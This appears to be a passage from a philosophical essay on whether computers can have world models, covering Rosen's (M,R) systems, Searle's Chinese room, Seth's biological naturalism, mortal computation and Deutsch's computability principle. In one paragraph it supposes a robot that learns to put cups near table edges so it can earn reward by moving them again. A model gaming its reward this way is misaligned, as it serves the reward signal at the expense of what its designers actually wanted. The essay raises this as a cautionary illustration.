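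WW = G(WW)

so WW is an f that satisfies the equation, and B and Φ follow from it. In programming terms, f writes a program B, which writes a program Φ, which writes f. Mossio and colleagues call this "a quite ordinary circularity in functional programming." *Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems* (2025) accepts that the lambda calculus solves Rosen's equations in this way.

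The solution shows that this kind of circularity doesn't make a system uncomputable. It doesn't describe any real metabolism, and Mossio and colleagues offer it only as proof that a solution exists. They think a full model of life might still be uncomputable for other reasons, such as the chaotic behaviour of the fluid inside a cell.

The biochemist María Luz Cárdenas and colleagues objected in 2010 that this leaves out part of Rosen's system. For Rosen, B is everything that metabolism makes, and only some of those products act as catalysts. The lambda expression uses one symbol for both the products and the catalysts. They also pointed out that Rosen's definition requires the machine to stop, whereas expanding WW gives G(WW), then G(G(WW)), and so on without end.

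The complaint about B seems fair as a point about biology, although a more detailed program could treat the catalysts separately. The complaint about stopping is weaker, because a program that prints the digits of π never stops either, but it computes every digit. Turing's 1936 paper was largely about machines that print digits forever. If Rosen's proof excludes programs that don't stop, it excludes much of what computers ordinarily do.

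Other defenders of Rosen, including his former student Aloisius Louie, say the loop is uncomputable because it is impredicative, meaning that it defines something in terms of a collection to which that thing belongs. "The tallest person in the room" is such a definition, and we can identify that person by measuring everyone there. Mossio and colleagues deny that Rosen's loop is impredicative, and add that some impredicative systems in logic are computable. Anthony Chemero and Michael Turvey argued in 2006 that impredicativity makes a system uncomputable, but accepted two years later that it does not necessarily do so.

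### Simulated molecules and simulated time

In *Rosen's (M,R) system in process algebra*, Gatherer and Galpin (2013) wrote a program in which the loop consists of chemical reactions. For example, a molecule of B binds to a molecule of Φ, and the pair either separates or becomes a molecule of f and a free molecule of Φ. The supply of A stays constant, and the other molecules gradually decay. With one group of settings, the system settled at about 577 molecules of Φ, 495 of B and 286 of f. With another group, equations for the average behaviour predicted that the system would survive, but in one run with random events it "died," and no reactions took place after time 500.

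So a program can reproduce a loop in which the system makes all its own catalysts, and can reproduce its collapse. Gatherer and Galpin don't claim to have refuted Rosen. Louie had already dismissed a similar program as merely a simulation, and theirs is open to the same reply. Rosen also held that such systems, unlike every running program, do not pass through a series of states. Gatherer and Galpin consider this unresolved, but note that textbook diagrams of metabolism also leave out time, and this doesn't lead anyone to conclude that cells exist outside time.

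Korbak's *Self-organisation, (M, R)–systems and enactive cognitive science* also focuses on time. It objects that Rosen's argument treats living systems as unchanging in time and independent of their material, and says that including time in the system makes the argument invalid. If today's enzymes help make tomorrow's repair system, and that makes the next day's enzymes, a computer can work through the loop one day at a time. This doesn't show that Rosen made a mistake about his own diagram, but the diagram leaves out time, and real cells exist in time.

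López-Díaz and colleagues use Korbak's method to turn Hofmeyr's version into a series of probabilities that a computer can sample. They nevertheless conclude that life is "hypercomputational," or beyond any Turing machine, because representing it takes a group of automata that exchange messages. This doesn't seem to follow, because a single computer can simulate a group of ordinary automata by giving each a turn and passing on the messages. The group could exceed a Turing machine only if one of the automata or its input already contained something uncomputable.

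### What Louie's defence leaves open

According to *From Maps to Metabolism*, Louie completed Rosen's proof and showed that a system either has closure or doesn't, so adding more mechanical parts could never produce it.

A property can be all or nothing and still be reachable in small steps. A ring of people holding hands is either closed or open, yet people can form one by joining hands one at a time. Closure presumably arose at least once from chemistry that lacked it, when the first cells formed. Louie himself has stressed that Rosen thought life was uncomputable, not that artificial life was impossible.

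Hofmeyr describes a related "starting problem." If each part of a cell needs the others to work, none can start unless all are already present. New cells avoid this problem because they inherit working parts from a parent cell, and a programmer can solve it in a simulation by including enough of the parts at the start.

Much of the remaining dispute depends on what counts as a model. For Rosen, the causes in a model must be arranged like the causes in the organism. In a simulation, the enzymes are instead data that the computer's processor acts on. Mossio and colleagues claim only that a program can simulate the loop. They agree with Rosen that no program can be a model in his strict sense, since no computer produces its own processor by running.

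If that is what Rosen meant, he was probably right that life has no computable model. But Rosen's supporters grant that a simulation can predict very well, even if it may be hard to tell why it goes wrong. A world model only has to predict what will happen and what effects actions would have. The strict sense of "model" therefore gives us no reason to think that a computer can't have a world model, especially of a cup.

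### Goals of one's own

Even a perfect simulation of a cell would not be a cell, and many people who hold this view think that a computer lacks something else as a result. Jaeger and colleagues argue roughly as follows:

1. An organism has to keep producing itself, so it has at least one goal that nobody gave it, which is to stay alive.
2. Because it can die, it has a reason to pursue that goal.
3. Things can be good, bad or relevant only for something that has goals of its own.
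4. Machines have only the purposes that people give them, and nothing to lose.
5. So nothing is good, bad or relevant for a machine.

Jaeger and colleagues apply this idea even to bacteria. A bacterium swims towards sugar and away from poison, and doing so requires no intention or awareness. But sugar is good for the bacterium whether or not anyone is watching, because it helps the bacterium go on existing. They call this behaviour a simple kind of anticipation, since the bacterium acts on an inherited expectation about where food will be.

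*From Maps to Metabolism* uses the philosopher Mark Bickhard's work to connect this with truth and error. In his account, an organism's representation is correct if acting on it helps the organism maintain itself, and incorrect if it doesn't. A bacterium that swims towards something sweet but poisonous is wrong by its own standard, whereas a thermostat that misreads the temperature is wrong only by the standard of whoever wants the room warm.

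Staying alive is a poor measure of whether a world model is accurate. A hiker who mistakes a stick for a snake and jumps back is wrong about the stick, but the habit of jumping back may well save her life. An astronomer can be right about a distant galaxy without living any longer. Correct prediction is a simpler standard, and a robot's model can meet or fail it. If the robot predicts that a cup will fall and it doesn't, the prediction was wrong, whether or not the robot has anything at stake.

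### Whose goals are they?

Jaeger and colleagues are right that there is an important difference between a bacterium, which maintains itself by reaching its food, and a robot, which does nothing to maintain itself when it saves a cup. But it isn't obvious that a goal has to serve survival to belong to the one who pursues it.

Suppose the woman in the kitchen wants to save the cup because it was a present from her grandmother. The cup won't help her stay alive, and she might cut her hand trying to catch it. People also climb dangerous mountains and give their lives for strangers. Jaeger treats self-sacrifice and suicide as exceptions, and says that most self-sacrifice benefits an organism's relatives or others of its species. That may explain how such behaviour evolved, but the woman's reason for saving the cup is still her affection for her grandmother. If this goal is hers, a goal can belong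 to someone without aiming at self-preservation.

Jaeger and colleagues could reply that she can have such goals only because she is alive and began with simpler ones. People may come to have goals this way, but it doesn't follow that everything else must.

People did not choose their most basic goals either. Natural selection gave them hunger and fear, much as training gives a network its tendencies. A defender of the view can answer that selection shaped the organism but does not direct its actions, whereas a machine acts on somebody's behalf. Most machines today do, but a robot could keep pursuing its goal after its makers had died and everyone had forgotten why they built it. It would then act on nobody's behalf, even though its goal came from outside.

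Mortality doesn't seem to separate organisms from machines either. A robot that has to find a charger before its battery runs out can also fail to keep itself going. Someone could switch it on again later, but doctors can likewise freeze a human embryo, stopping its metabolism almost completely, and thaw it years later.

### What a robot's goals change

A robot's goals can make things relevant to its task whether or not the goals are its own. According to Jaeger and colleagues, a feature of a situation is relevant to an organism if it helps or hinders what the organism is trying to do. By the same reasoning, if a robot's goal is to keep cups from breaking, a cup near the edge of a table is relevant and the colour of the curtains isn't, no matter who set the goal. This point concerns where the goal comes from, while the regress about relevance concerns how a program could find the cup.

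Jaeger makes the more practical claim that an algorithm always builds its model of the world to serve someone else's purposes. The software of a self-driving car, he says, models traffic and not the world in general. A person who has only ever worried about cups falling can suddenly need to know whether a cup would hold paint. If she has learned about cups in general, she can use that knowledge for the new goal, but a narrowly trained robot may have learned nothing useful.

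This is a disadvantage of narrow goals, but not of all goals that come from outside. Engineers can train a system to predict what happens next in a wide range of situations, then use its predictions for tasks nobody had in mind during training. Some organisms have goals of their own but very narrow models. A tick waiting on a blade of grass, for example, responds to little more than warmth and the smell of a passing animal.

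Badly chosen goals cause another problem. If designers reward a robot for each cup it moves away from an edge, it may learn to put cups near edges so that it can move them again. A person would see that this was pointless, but the robot's world model may be excellent, since it correctly predicted which actions would earn a reward. Evolution produces similar failures. People crave sugar because it was scarce for their ancestors, and many now eat enough to harm themselves.

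Suppose engineers copied all the weights of a robot that had learned to protect itself into a second robot with an identical body. The two robots would have different histories, but they would make the same predictions in the same situation. The origin of a goal can affect what a system learns, but once the system has learned it, that origin has no further effect on its predictions.

*From Maps to Metabolism* comes close to granting this. It allows that two systems might share the same pattern of causes and effects even if only one metabolises, and says the other would still lack any stake in its own future. But if the pattern is the same, both would reach for the cup at the same moment. The paper also follows Louie in allowing that an economy or an AI network might have predictive models without being alive, though it says only a living thing makes and repairs its model from within its own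 metabolism. This makes self-production a condition for life and, in the paper's view, for consciousness, but not for having a world model.

One of the paper's examples is *Stentor*, a single-celled pond organism with no nervous system. If someone taps it repeatedly, it contracts less often, because chemical changes alter the receptors on its surface. It can pass this learned response to its daughter cells when it divides. The paper concludes that in this organism the chemistry is the learning, with no program involved. This is good evidence that learning doesn't require a brain, but not that it requires metabolism, because a very short program can also respond less and less to a repeated signal.

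### Would a simulated organism have goals?

Computer scientists have written programs that behave rather like organisms. In the early 1990s, the ecologist Thomas Ray created Tierra, a world inside a computer where small programs copy themselves, mutate and compete for memory and processing time. *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Artificial Life* describes two views of such programs, one that they are tools for studying life and the other that they are themselves alive.

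*From Maps to Metabolism* would reject the claim that a simulated cell has goals. A simulated cell makes no protein, just as a simulated storm makes no rain, and the computer keeps running whether the simulated cell lives or dies. If having a goal requires a body that physically produces itself, then a simulated cell has no goals, however accurately the program imitates a real cell's chemistry.

Simulated rain wets nothing, but a simulated calculation is a real calculation, and a simulated goal may be a real goal in the same way. A simulated bacterium could take in simulated sugar, use it to rebuild its simulated membrane, and fall apart when the sugar ran out. If it searched for sugar when its supply was low and tried another route when blocked, we could naturally say that its goal was to find sugar. Functionalists would call this a real goal, though a very simple one. It would be about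 sugar in the simulation, as a living bacterium's goal is about sugar in a pond.

The simulated bacterium exists only because a computer keeps applying the rules of its world, but a real bacterium also depends on laws of chemistry that it doesn't maintain and on energy from outside. A better objection is that the simulated bacterium can't really suffer or benefit, so its goals don't matter to it the way ours matter to us. That may be correct, but the same is probably true of a real bacterium, which Jaeger and colleagues describe as having no awareness. If goals without awareness are enough for a bacterium to know its world, a defender of the view needs another reason to say they aren't enough for a program.

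The most plausible reason is that the bacterium is physically making itself and the program isn't. This would rule out digital computers, but not every artefact. *From Maps to Metabolism* leaves open the possibility that a non-biological system could have the right physical organisation, and Jaeger expects that if anyone ever creates artificial general intelligence, it will come out of a biology laboratory.

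## The view that a living body or conscious experience is required

Jaeger and colleagues think that even a bacterium, which has no awareness, can know a world. Other philosophers and scientists think that a mind like ours requires conscious experience, and some add that experience requires a living body. By experience they mean what the philosopher Thomas Nagel described, that there is something it is like to be a creature, as there probably is for a bat and isn't for a stone. They mostly discuss whether machines could feel or understand, so applying their conclusions to world models requires a further argument.

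### The Chinese room

In 1980, John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rule book in English. People outside pass in slips of paper with Chinese characters on them. The man looks up the characters by their shapes, copies out the ones the rules tell him to send in reply, and passes them back. The rules are so good that the people outside think they are writing to a native speaker.

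Searle was thinking of programs that answered questions about short stories. In one of his examples, a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant, it arrives burnt, and he storms out without paying. The story leaves out whether he ate it, but anyone who knows restaurants will guess that he didn't. The man in Searle's Chinese room gives the same answer in Chinese without knowing that the story is about a hamburger. A computer running the program does only what he does, so Searle concluded that running a program isn't enough for understanding.

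According to the systems reply, the man is only one part of a system, much like the processor in a computer, and the man, the rules and the paper together understand Chinese. Searle answered that if the man memorised the rule book and worked outdoors, he would be the whole system and still wouldn't understand Chinese. But the man might then contain two systems that share a brain and little else. He would write "no" when asked in Chinese whether the customer ate the hamburger, but he wouldn't know what he had written if someone then asked him in English.

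Our intuitions about the man in Searle's Chinese room are hard to trust, because nobody could do what he does. A language model with 100 billion weights needs about 200 billion steps of arithmetic to produce one word. A man doing one step a second without sleeping would take more than 6,000 years. We are therefore guessing about something very unlike a man with a book, though this doesn't refute Searle, whose point is about what is possible in principle.

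The robot reply is that the room lacks a connection to the world, so engineers should put the program in a robot with a camera and arms. *From Maps to Metabolism* agrees with Searle that this reply implicitly abandons the idea that thinking is only symbol handling. The robot also doesn't help the man. If he sits inside it, the camera just gives him more symbols, and some of the symbols he copies out move the arms, so he could save a cup without knowing there was one.

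Searle thought that brains are machines and that machines can therefore think, but only machines with "internal causal powers equivalent to those of brains." He compared thinking to photosynthesis, which depends on a particular chemistry. He didn't identify these powers.

Searle assumes, however, that the room answers correctly. To do that for stories nobody has listed in advance, the rule book must somehow encode how customers behave when their food arrives burnt. Something in the room therefore predicts what happens in restaurants, even if nothing in it understands them.

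### Seth on prediction and the living body

The neuroscientist Anil Seth is more definite about what brains have and programs lack. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), he defends biological naturalism, the view that only living things can be conscious, though perhaps not all of them are. He allows that life might not have to be based on carbon and that his case may be wrong.

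Seth starts from predictive processing, a family of theories that includes predictive coding. On these theories, the woman in the kitchen sees a cup because a cup is her brain's best guess about what is causing the signals from her eyes. Her brain also predicts signals from inside her body, mainly to control the body's state. When she stands up, her blood pressure has to rise briefly or she will faint. In Seth's account, her brain predicts the blood pressure she needs and acts to make the prediction true. He links emotions to this kind of prediction because they feel good or bad and concern how the body is doing. He suggests that prediction may have evolved to keep bodies alive, and that our experience of cups and tables grew out of it.

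Seth extends this to single cells using the free energy principle, developed mainly by the neuroscientist Karl Friston. The surprise of a signal is the negative logarithm of its probability. Free energy is that surprise plus a penalty for how far the brain's guess about the signal's cause is from the best possible guess.

Suppose the woman has a 10 percent chance of having a fever. A fever would make her feel hot 90 percent of the time, and she feels hot 10 percent of the time when she is well. The total probability of feeling hot is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, so the surprise is −ln 0.18, or 1.71. If she does feel hot, the probability of a fever rises to 50 percent. If her brain is instead 90 percent sure of a fever, the free energy is 2.08. Correcting the guess to 50 percent lowers it to 1.71, and to lower it further she has to act, perhaps by opening a window. Once she no longer feels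 hot, the surprise is 0.20.

A living thing has to stay within the narrow range of states it can survive in, and according to this theory it does so by keeping its surprise low on average. Seth thinks perception and metabolism may, in some physical sense, both minimise the same quantity. He acknowledges that the principle is much disputed, especially its link to self-production.

Seth also argues that a brain's program can't be cleanly separated from its hardware. Some nerve cells seem to fire partly to prevent a build-up of damaging chemicals, so the same spike may carry a signal and protect the cell. Nitric oxide, which also carries signals, diffuses through cell membranes, so a silicon replacement for a neuron would have to detect it in an impractical number of places. Seth therefore doubts Chalmers's thought experiment about replacing neurons with chips. Lerchner makes a similar point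 about mechanical hearts, which pump blood but don't release the hormones a living heart releases.

These are good reasons to doubt that anyone could swap a brain's parts for chips without changing how it works, but weaker reasons to think a machine needs the same parts. For example, a chip that produces no damaging chemicals doesn't need spikes to stop them from building up.

### Mortal computation

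In 2022, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton described a kind of computer that would also lack a clear separation between program and hardware. Ordinary computing is "immortal" because a program can outlast any machine it runs on. Running a program identically on every machine takes energy, because the hardware has to represent every 1 and 0 reliably. Hinton suggested saving that energy by letting each device learn to use its own imperfect parts. He called this mortal computation, because what a device has learned dies with it.

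The program that predicts how far a cup will slide has a single weight. Training brings that weight to 3, and anyone can copy the number to another computer. The weight could instead be the setting of an electrical part. If the part in device A is 10 percent stronger than its setting, training will bring the setting to about 2.73, because 2.73 × 1.1 is about 3. If an engineer copies 2.73 to device B, whose part is 10 percent weaker than its setting, the effective weight is about 2.45. For a push of 2 units, device B predicts 4.9 centimetres when the right answer is 6.

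Something like this has happened by accident. In the 1990s, Adrian Thompson used an imitation of natural selection to configure computer chips. Some of the resulting designs depended on room temperature, and he tried to fix this by evolving them in fridges set to different temperatures.

Seth argues that brains use too little energy to be doing immortal computation. If they compute at all, their computations are probably mortal, and ordinary AI hardware may be unable to run them. He likes this argument because it gives even people who think the brain is a computer a reason to doubt that AI could be conscious.

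But device B can still learn to predict slides. It can train on real cups or train to match device A's predictions, which is how Hinton proposed passing knowledge between such devices. Similarly, a father can teach his daughter that cups break without copying his synapses. Mortality makes a world model hard to copy exactly, but it doesn't prevent a different device from making the same predictions.

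### Spiders, frogs and definitions of life

Seth's article appeared with commentaries, some by people who share his sympathies. In *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2025) welcomes the emphasis on biology but thinks Seth gives prediction too large a role. A male funnel-web spider can spend years ambushing prey from his den, with few surprises, but to mate he has to leave it and face many. Corals release their eggs and sperm into the sea and never find out whether they chose a good moment. Godfrey-Smith concludes that animals predict in order to act, rather than acting to make their sensations more predictable.

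If he is right, the link between life and world models is weaker than in Seth's account. A coral can live well without any feedback on how its actions turned out. Predicting well is different from staying alive, even if animals often use prediction to survive.

Johannes Kleiner's *Defining Biological Naturalism* objects that most of the properties Seth discusses may not remain unique to living things. Engineers already build AI systems that use predictive processing, chips that work in continuous time, and robots with bodies. Hinton proposed mortal computation with industrial uses in mind. A biological naturalist who says one of these properties is the source of consciousness may soon have to accept that some machine has it. If the naturalist then keeps switching to properties that machines don't yet have, the choice rests only on what machines currently lack.

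Kleiner suggests defining biological naturalism as the claim that no formal description captures what makes organisms conscious. If people need a formal description of whatever they build, this claim would mean they could never build a conscious thing by design. But it is hard to see what evidence could support the claim, and people also make things without fully describing them, as when they train a neural network.

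In *Diverse Intelligence*, the biologist Michael Levin argues that we are very unlikely to be able to set convincing limits on what could be conscious, given the surprising abilities of very simple systems and the existence of hybrids of evolved and engineered material. Seth cites Levin's xenobots, clusters of frog cells that organise themselves and move around in ways frog cells normally don't, as a sign of how much living matter can do. Levin's argument is a reason to be cautious about setting limits, but it doesn't show that silicon could be conscious.

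Schwitzgebel divides biological naturalists into those who think computers will lack some ability and those who think computers are made of the wrong material, and he challenges both groups. He asks the first group to pick the simplest animal they consider conscious, perhaps a frog. They must then hold that no ordinary computer could ever match that animal's behaviour and general abilities. He grants that computers are still not very good at acting in real time in a complicated world, but sees no reason in principle why they couldn't be.

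Anyone who thinks consciousness depends on what a being is made of has to explain why the material matters when the abilities are the same. Intelligent aliens have plausibly evolved in many different materials, and it would be odd if only those made like us were conscious. If the material did matter, consciousness would also make no difference to learning, planning or cooperation, although most people assume it does something useful. Schwitzgebel doesn't rule out that the material matters. But anyone who accepts that a computer could have all of a person's abilities already accepts that it could predict as well as a person.

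### Lerchner's interpreter

Lerchner, a researcher at Google DeepMind who writes in a personal capacity, published his argument in March 2026. He says it doesn't require a finished theory of consciousness. His claim that computation needs an experiencing "mapmaker" rests on an account of where concepts come from. Most functionalists, he says, assume that physics gives rise to computation and computation to consciousness. He puts computation last:

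Physics → Consciousness → Concepts → Computation

Lerchner argues that someone has to experience many red things before she can form the concept of red. A program can sort photographs by colour without experiencing anything, but he calls the resulting group a dense region in a space of numbers, not a concept. In his account, computation comes after both experience and concepts, because a person has to assign physical tokens, such as voltages in a chip, to concepts she already has. He concludes that a program can't produce the experience it depends on.

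He illustrates this with a device that steps through a fixed series of voltages. The series could stand for a melody, the same melody backwards, or stock prices, and nothing in the voltages makes one interpretation more correct than the others.

The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini has argued that a machine's own organisation determines which states count as the same digit. Lerchner replies that physics can make a voltage stable, but only a mapmaker can make it a symbol. Yet the next transistor in a circuit responds almost identically to 4.9 and 5.0 volts, whether or not anyone has interpreted them. A program needs only this grouping to run, although the grouping doesn't determine what the digits are about.

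A robot's body helps settle what its voltages represent. If certain voltages appear whenever a cup is near an edge, and then cause an arm to move the cup, it would be unreasonable to read them as stock prices. Lerchner agrees that sensors and motors can connect a system's symbols to things in the world, but denies that this produces experience. He calls the view that it does the "transduction fallacy." He argues that sensors turn physical forces into numbers and motors turn numbers back into forces, so the program between them only handles numbers.

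A post on the blog Strix Research, signed by an AI system, objects that this would also rule out perception in animals. Cells in the eye turn continuous changes in light into separate spikes, and the rest of the brain receives only spikes. The source carries no authority, but the objection is good. Lerchner's paper offers a reply of sorts, that the mapmaker is the whole organism rather than a decoder inside the brain. He says that the organism's metabolism divides up its surroundings without following an algorithm, and that experience is a given for an organism.

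But the question is still whether metabolism can do something that a circuit can't. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* argues that a critic of machine consciousness has to name the structure that machines lack and explain why consciousness requires it. Lerchner refers to "specific thermodynamic organizations" but doesn't identify them.

Lerchner's argument about causes has a similar gap. He says a logic gate switches because a voltage crosses a threshold, never because something hurts, but a neuron also fires when a voltage crosses a threshold. Lerchner can answer that in a brain the pain is the physical activity, but a functionalist can give the same answer about a chip.

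### Does a world model need experience?

Even if Lerchner is right, machines could still have world models as people usually define them. He concludes that AI developers are building "increasingly accurate predictive maps." He denies that these maps contain concepts, because a concept in his sense requires experience. But he doesn't argue that the lack of experience will make their predictions less accurate.

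Seth distinguishes intelligence, which is about what a system can do, from consciousness, which is about whether being that system feels like anything. He thinks that neither logic nor the laws of nature require the two to occur together, although they may depend on each other in practice. Because intelligence is about doing, he says, a good enough simulation of an intelligent process may count as the real thing. Computers do play chess, for example, even if they lack understanding. So even if his main argument is entirely correct, it may limit what machines can feel without limiting what they can predict or do.

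He raises the possibility that some forms of intelligence depend on biological processes that no computer could simulate well enough, but he doesn't offer a proven case. He mentions that AI still has trouble with some things people seem to do consciously, such as adapting quickly to new situations, judging how much they know and learning from a few examples. But he thinks engineers could probably build useful versions of these abilities in ways different enough from the brain to make accidental consciousness unlikely. This view would make little sense if the abilities required consciousness.

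To establish the stronger claim, someone would have to identify a prediction or decision that people can make only with the help of conscious experience, and show that no unconscious process could make it equally well. They would also have to show that machines can't be conscious, which is the only part that Seth and Lerchner argue for at length.

In 2008, Beatrice de Gelder and colleagues described a man who was blind because strokes had destroyed the visual cortex on both sides of his brain. He walked down a corridor full of obstacles without hitting any of them, so his brain was evidently using visual information to guide his steps without giving him conscious sight. But people with this condition, called blindsight, usually have to be prompted to use what they can't consciously see, and they do much worse than people with ordinary vision. Conscious experience may therefore help people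 use information freely, or the damage may have removed both the experience and some other process that lets them do so. Under either explanation, we still wouldn't know whether a machine would need experience to do the same.

Some knowledge seems to require experience. The woman in the kitchen knows how it feels to spill hot coffee on her hand. A robot that feels nothing could predict that she will drop the cup, run her hand under the tap and be more careful tomorrow, but it wouldn't know what the burn felt like. If a human world model includes that knowledge, the robot's model is missing something, even if all its predictions are correct.

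## The view that nothing rules machines out

In "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (1950), Turing listed things that people said a machine would never do, such as fall in love, enjoy strawberries and cream, learn from experience or do something really new. He noted that people seldom supported these claims, and suspected that they were generalising from the machines they had seen, most of which did one narrow job. People who share his outlook think that the woman in the kitchen has a world model because of what goes on in her brain, and they see no reason why a machine couldn't carry out the same processes or get the same results in another way.

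### What makes something a belief about a cup

A ticket machine illustrates what functionalists mean by a state defined by its causes and effects. Suppose it sells £2 tickets and takes only £1 coins. In state A, a coin produces nothing and moves the machine to state B. In state B, a coin produces a ticket and moves the machine back to state A. Anything that follows these two rules has both states, whether it uses levers or a chip.

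For a functionalist, the woman's belief that the cup is near the edge is a much more complicated state of the same sort. Seeing the cup there causes the belief. The belief and her wish to keep the cup together cause her to reach for it, and to hurry if she also believes that the cat is on the table. Any state with all the right causes and effects is that belief.

If functionalism is right, things made of very different materials could have the same mental state, which philosophers call multiple realisability. Hilary Putnam, who developed the view in the 1960s, used the example of an octopus. An octopus can presumably be hungry, but its nervous system is so unlike ours that its hunger and ours may have no physical state in common. This is good evidence that hunger doesn't require a human brain, but weaker evidence that a silicon machine could be hungry, because an octopus also has living neurons.

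### Replacing neurons one at a time

In Chalmers's example, a surgeon replaces one of the woman's neurons with a chip without disturbing the rest of her brain. The surgeon could go on to replace all of her roughly 86 billion neurons in the same way. She would then have no living neurons, but she would still save cups and could still say what would happen to a paper cup.

Each operation leaves the signals exactly as they were, so the small changes don't add up, unlike those made by removing a heap of sand one grain at a time. Real devices would be slightly inaccurate, so the argument also needs some reason to think that small errors wouldn't matter.

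Chalmers applied the thought experiment to conscious experience in 1995. If the woman had no experience after the operations, it must have faded gradually or vanished at one of them. Yet she would still have said that her coffee smelled as strong as ever. Chalmers found it hard to believe that a rational person could be so wrong about her own experience. John Searle imagined a patient who feels her experience shrinking while she hears her own voice say that all is well. Whichever of them is right, the woman would make the same predictions about the cup.

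The thought experiment assumes that chips could replace neurons, which Seth doubts because of nitric oxide. If a neuron did something that no Turing machine could compute, no digital device could replace it, though some other device might. To show that a digital device could, functionalists need to claim that computers can simulate what neurons do.

### Deutsch's principle

In *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer* (1985), the physicist David Deutsch stated his physical computability principle, that a universal computer can perfectly simulate any finite physical system that could exist. By "perfectly simulate," he meant that some program would make the computer indistinguishable from the system from outside. Someone who prepared both in the same way and made the same measurements would get each possible result with the same probability.

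Deutsch called this the Church–Turing principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls that name misleading, because neither Church nor Turing proposed anything like it.

In classical physics, a Turing machine can't perfectly simulate every physical system. A pendulum can be at any point in a continuous range, which contains far more points than a Turing machine has possible finite inputs. The machine can only approximate the pendulum, though to any desired accuracy. Deutsch therefore described a universal quantum computer and proved that it can perfectly simulate any real system with a finite number of distinguishable states.

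His proof relies on the fact that nothing is ever completely isolated from its surroundings. Suppose a programmer has two simulated coins, which land heads with probabilities 0.2 and 0.6. If she picks the first coin with probability 0.75 and the second with probability 0.25, the overall probability of heads is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.3. Other mixtures give every probability between 0.2 and 0.6. But no mixture always lands heads, because both coins sometimes land tails. A perfectly isolated system is like a coin that always lands heads, so the quantum computer can only approximate it. The third law of thermodynamics rules out perfect isolation, so an exact mixture exists for every real system of this kind.

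A brain probably has a finite number of distinguishable states. Deutsch cites a result from black hole physics that limits how many states can fit inside a surface of a given area. For a sphere 20 centimetres across, about the size of a head, the limit is roughly *e* raised to the power 10⁶⁸.

Landgrebe and Smith set out the argument that their opponents build on this principle:

1. The human brain is a finite physical system.
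2. Physical laws govern how it changes. In quantum mechanics, the state of a closed system at time *t* is e^(−iHt/ħ) times its starting state, where *H* describes the energies and interactions of its particles and ħ is a constant.
3. By Deutsch's principle, a universal quantum computer can simulate these changes as precisely as anyone likes.
4. So nothing in principle prevents a computer from simulating a brain.

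### Landgrebe and Smith's answers

Landgrebe and Smith reply that the principle is a conjecture about physics, and that modern physics has only very incomplete models of nature. They are right that it is a conjecture, and Deutsch himself wrote that the question must remain open until physicists understand the universe better. The argument therefore can't prove that a computer could simulate a brain.

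But doubts about the principle don't show that the brain is an exception to it. Nobody has found a physical process that is, and Landgrebe and Smith don't claim to have found one.

Their better objection, which underlies their main argument, is that nobody can obtain the equations and starting state for a brain's roughly 10²⁶ particles. Deutsch's principle implies that the right program exists but gives no way to find it. So even if a simulation is possible in principle, people may never be able to build one.

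That may well be true of a copy of one particular brain, but an engineer who wanted a machine with a human world model wouldn't need a particular starting state. The woman's brain changes state from moment to moment, and a stranger's brain has different connections, yet both people know what cups do. So an enormous number of starting states would work. The engineer would still have to find one, since most arrangements of 10²⁶ particles are nothing like a brain. But a growing embryo reaches a suitable state without anyone measuring its particles, so measuring them all can't be the only way to reach one.

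Landgrebe and Smith also argue that even an exact simulation of a brain would reproduce only one history of a non-ergodic system, and so would not be a predictive model of an open environment. They seem to overlook the predictions the simulated brain would make. If the woman expects a pushed cup to fall, an exact simulation that receives the same signals will make the same prediction. Under Deutsch's definition, a perfect simulation must also respond as the brain would to any input, including a cup the woman has never seen, so it cannot be limited to one history. The simulation would fail to foresee many things, but so does the woman, whose life is also a single history.

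### Details finer than the noise

A simulation might not have to include every particle. An article in The New Atlantis asks which physical properties of the brain a complete simulation of the mind could leave out. The randomness of the brain suggests a partial answer. Its molecules jostle constantly, and a nerve cell that receives the same input twice may respond differently, yet the woman reliably reaches the cup. The argument goes like this:

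1. Random disturbances keep shifting the brain's signals by small amounts.
2. The brain works anyway.
3. So its working can't depend on details too fine to survive those disturbances.
4. A program that keeps the coarser details and adds random disturbances of the same size should therefore work about as well.

Turing reasoned in a similar way in 1950 when he answered the objection that a digital machine could never imitate the nervous system because the nervous system is continuous. He granted that a small error about the size of an impulse reaching a neuron may make a large difference to the impulse the neuron sends on. But he thought a questioner could not use this to tell the machine from a person.

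Turing's example was the differential analyser, a machine that solves equations using continuously varying quantities. *Alan Turing and Neural Computation* notes that he was familiar with such machines and knew that computation need not be digital. A digital computer can't predict exactly what a differential analyser will give for π. But it can choose at random among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16, with probabilities of, say, 0.05, 0.15, 0.55, 0.19 and 0.06. Turing thought it would then be very hard to tell the two machines apart.

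The same thing happens in a simple model of a neuron. *Computation vs Information Processing* credits Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts with applying Turing's notion of computation to the brain in 1943. They described neurons as threshold units, which add up their inputs and fire if the total is above a fixed level. If that level is 1 and there is no noise, a total of 1.0000001 always makes the unit fire and a total of 0.9999999 never does, so the seventh decimal place can matter.

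With added noise that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1, the unit fires about half the time for either total, and the two probabilities differ by less than one in a million. If the total is instead 1.0437 and a computer rounds it to 1.044, the real unit fires 66.9 percent of the time and the simulated one 67.0 percent. Someone would have to watch hundreds of thousands of trials to notice the difference.

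The brain, however, can combine signals from many neurons to recover some details that noise hides in a single one. Suppose 10,000 units each have a total of exactly 1, and a rounding error raises every total by 0.01, a tenth of the noise. The chance that any one unit fires rises only from 50 to 54 percent. But the number of units that fire rises from about 5,000 to about 5,400, which is a clear effect of the error because chance alone would rarely change the number by more than 100.

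A simulation therefore needs more precision than the noise in one neuron suggests, but not unlimited precision. If the noise in different neurons is independent, averaging *N* signals reduces the noise by a factor of √*N*. For all 86 billion neurons in the brain, that factor is about 300,000, so the simulation would need five or six more decimal digits. Averaging over time would add a few more, but computers routinely work with about 16 digits.

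Some small differences between a brain and a simulation of it grow over time, as small differences in weather do. But the brain's own random disturbances grow in the same way, so its behavior in those cases is partly random, and a simulation doesn't have to match the random part.

By this argument, engineers would need to measure less, but they would still have to find the right equations. Landgrebe and Smith could say that nobody will ever find the equations for the coarser details either. If Penrose is right, some of what looks like noise may come from a process that no computer can reproduce, and random numbers would be a poor substitute for it.

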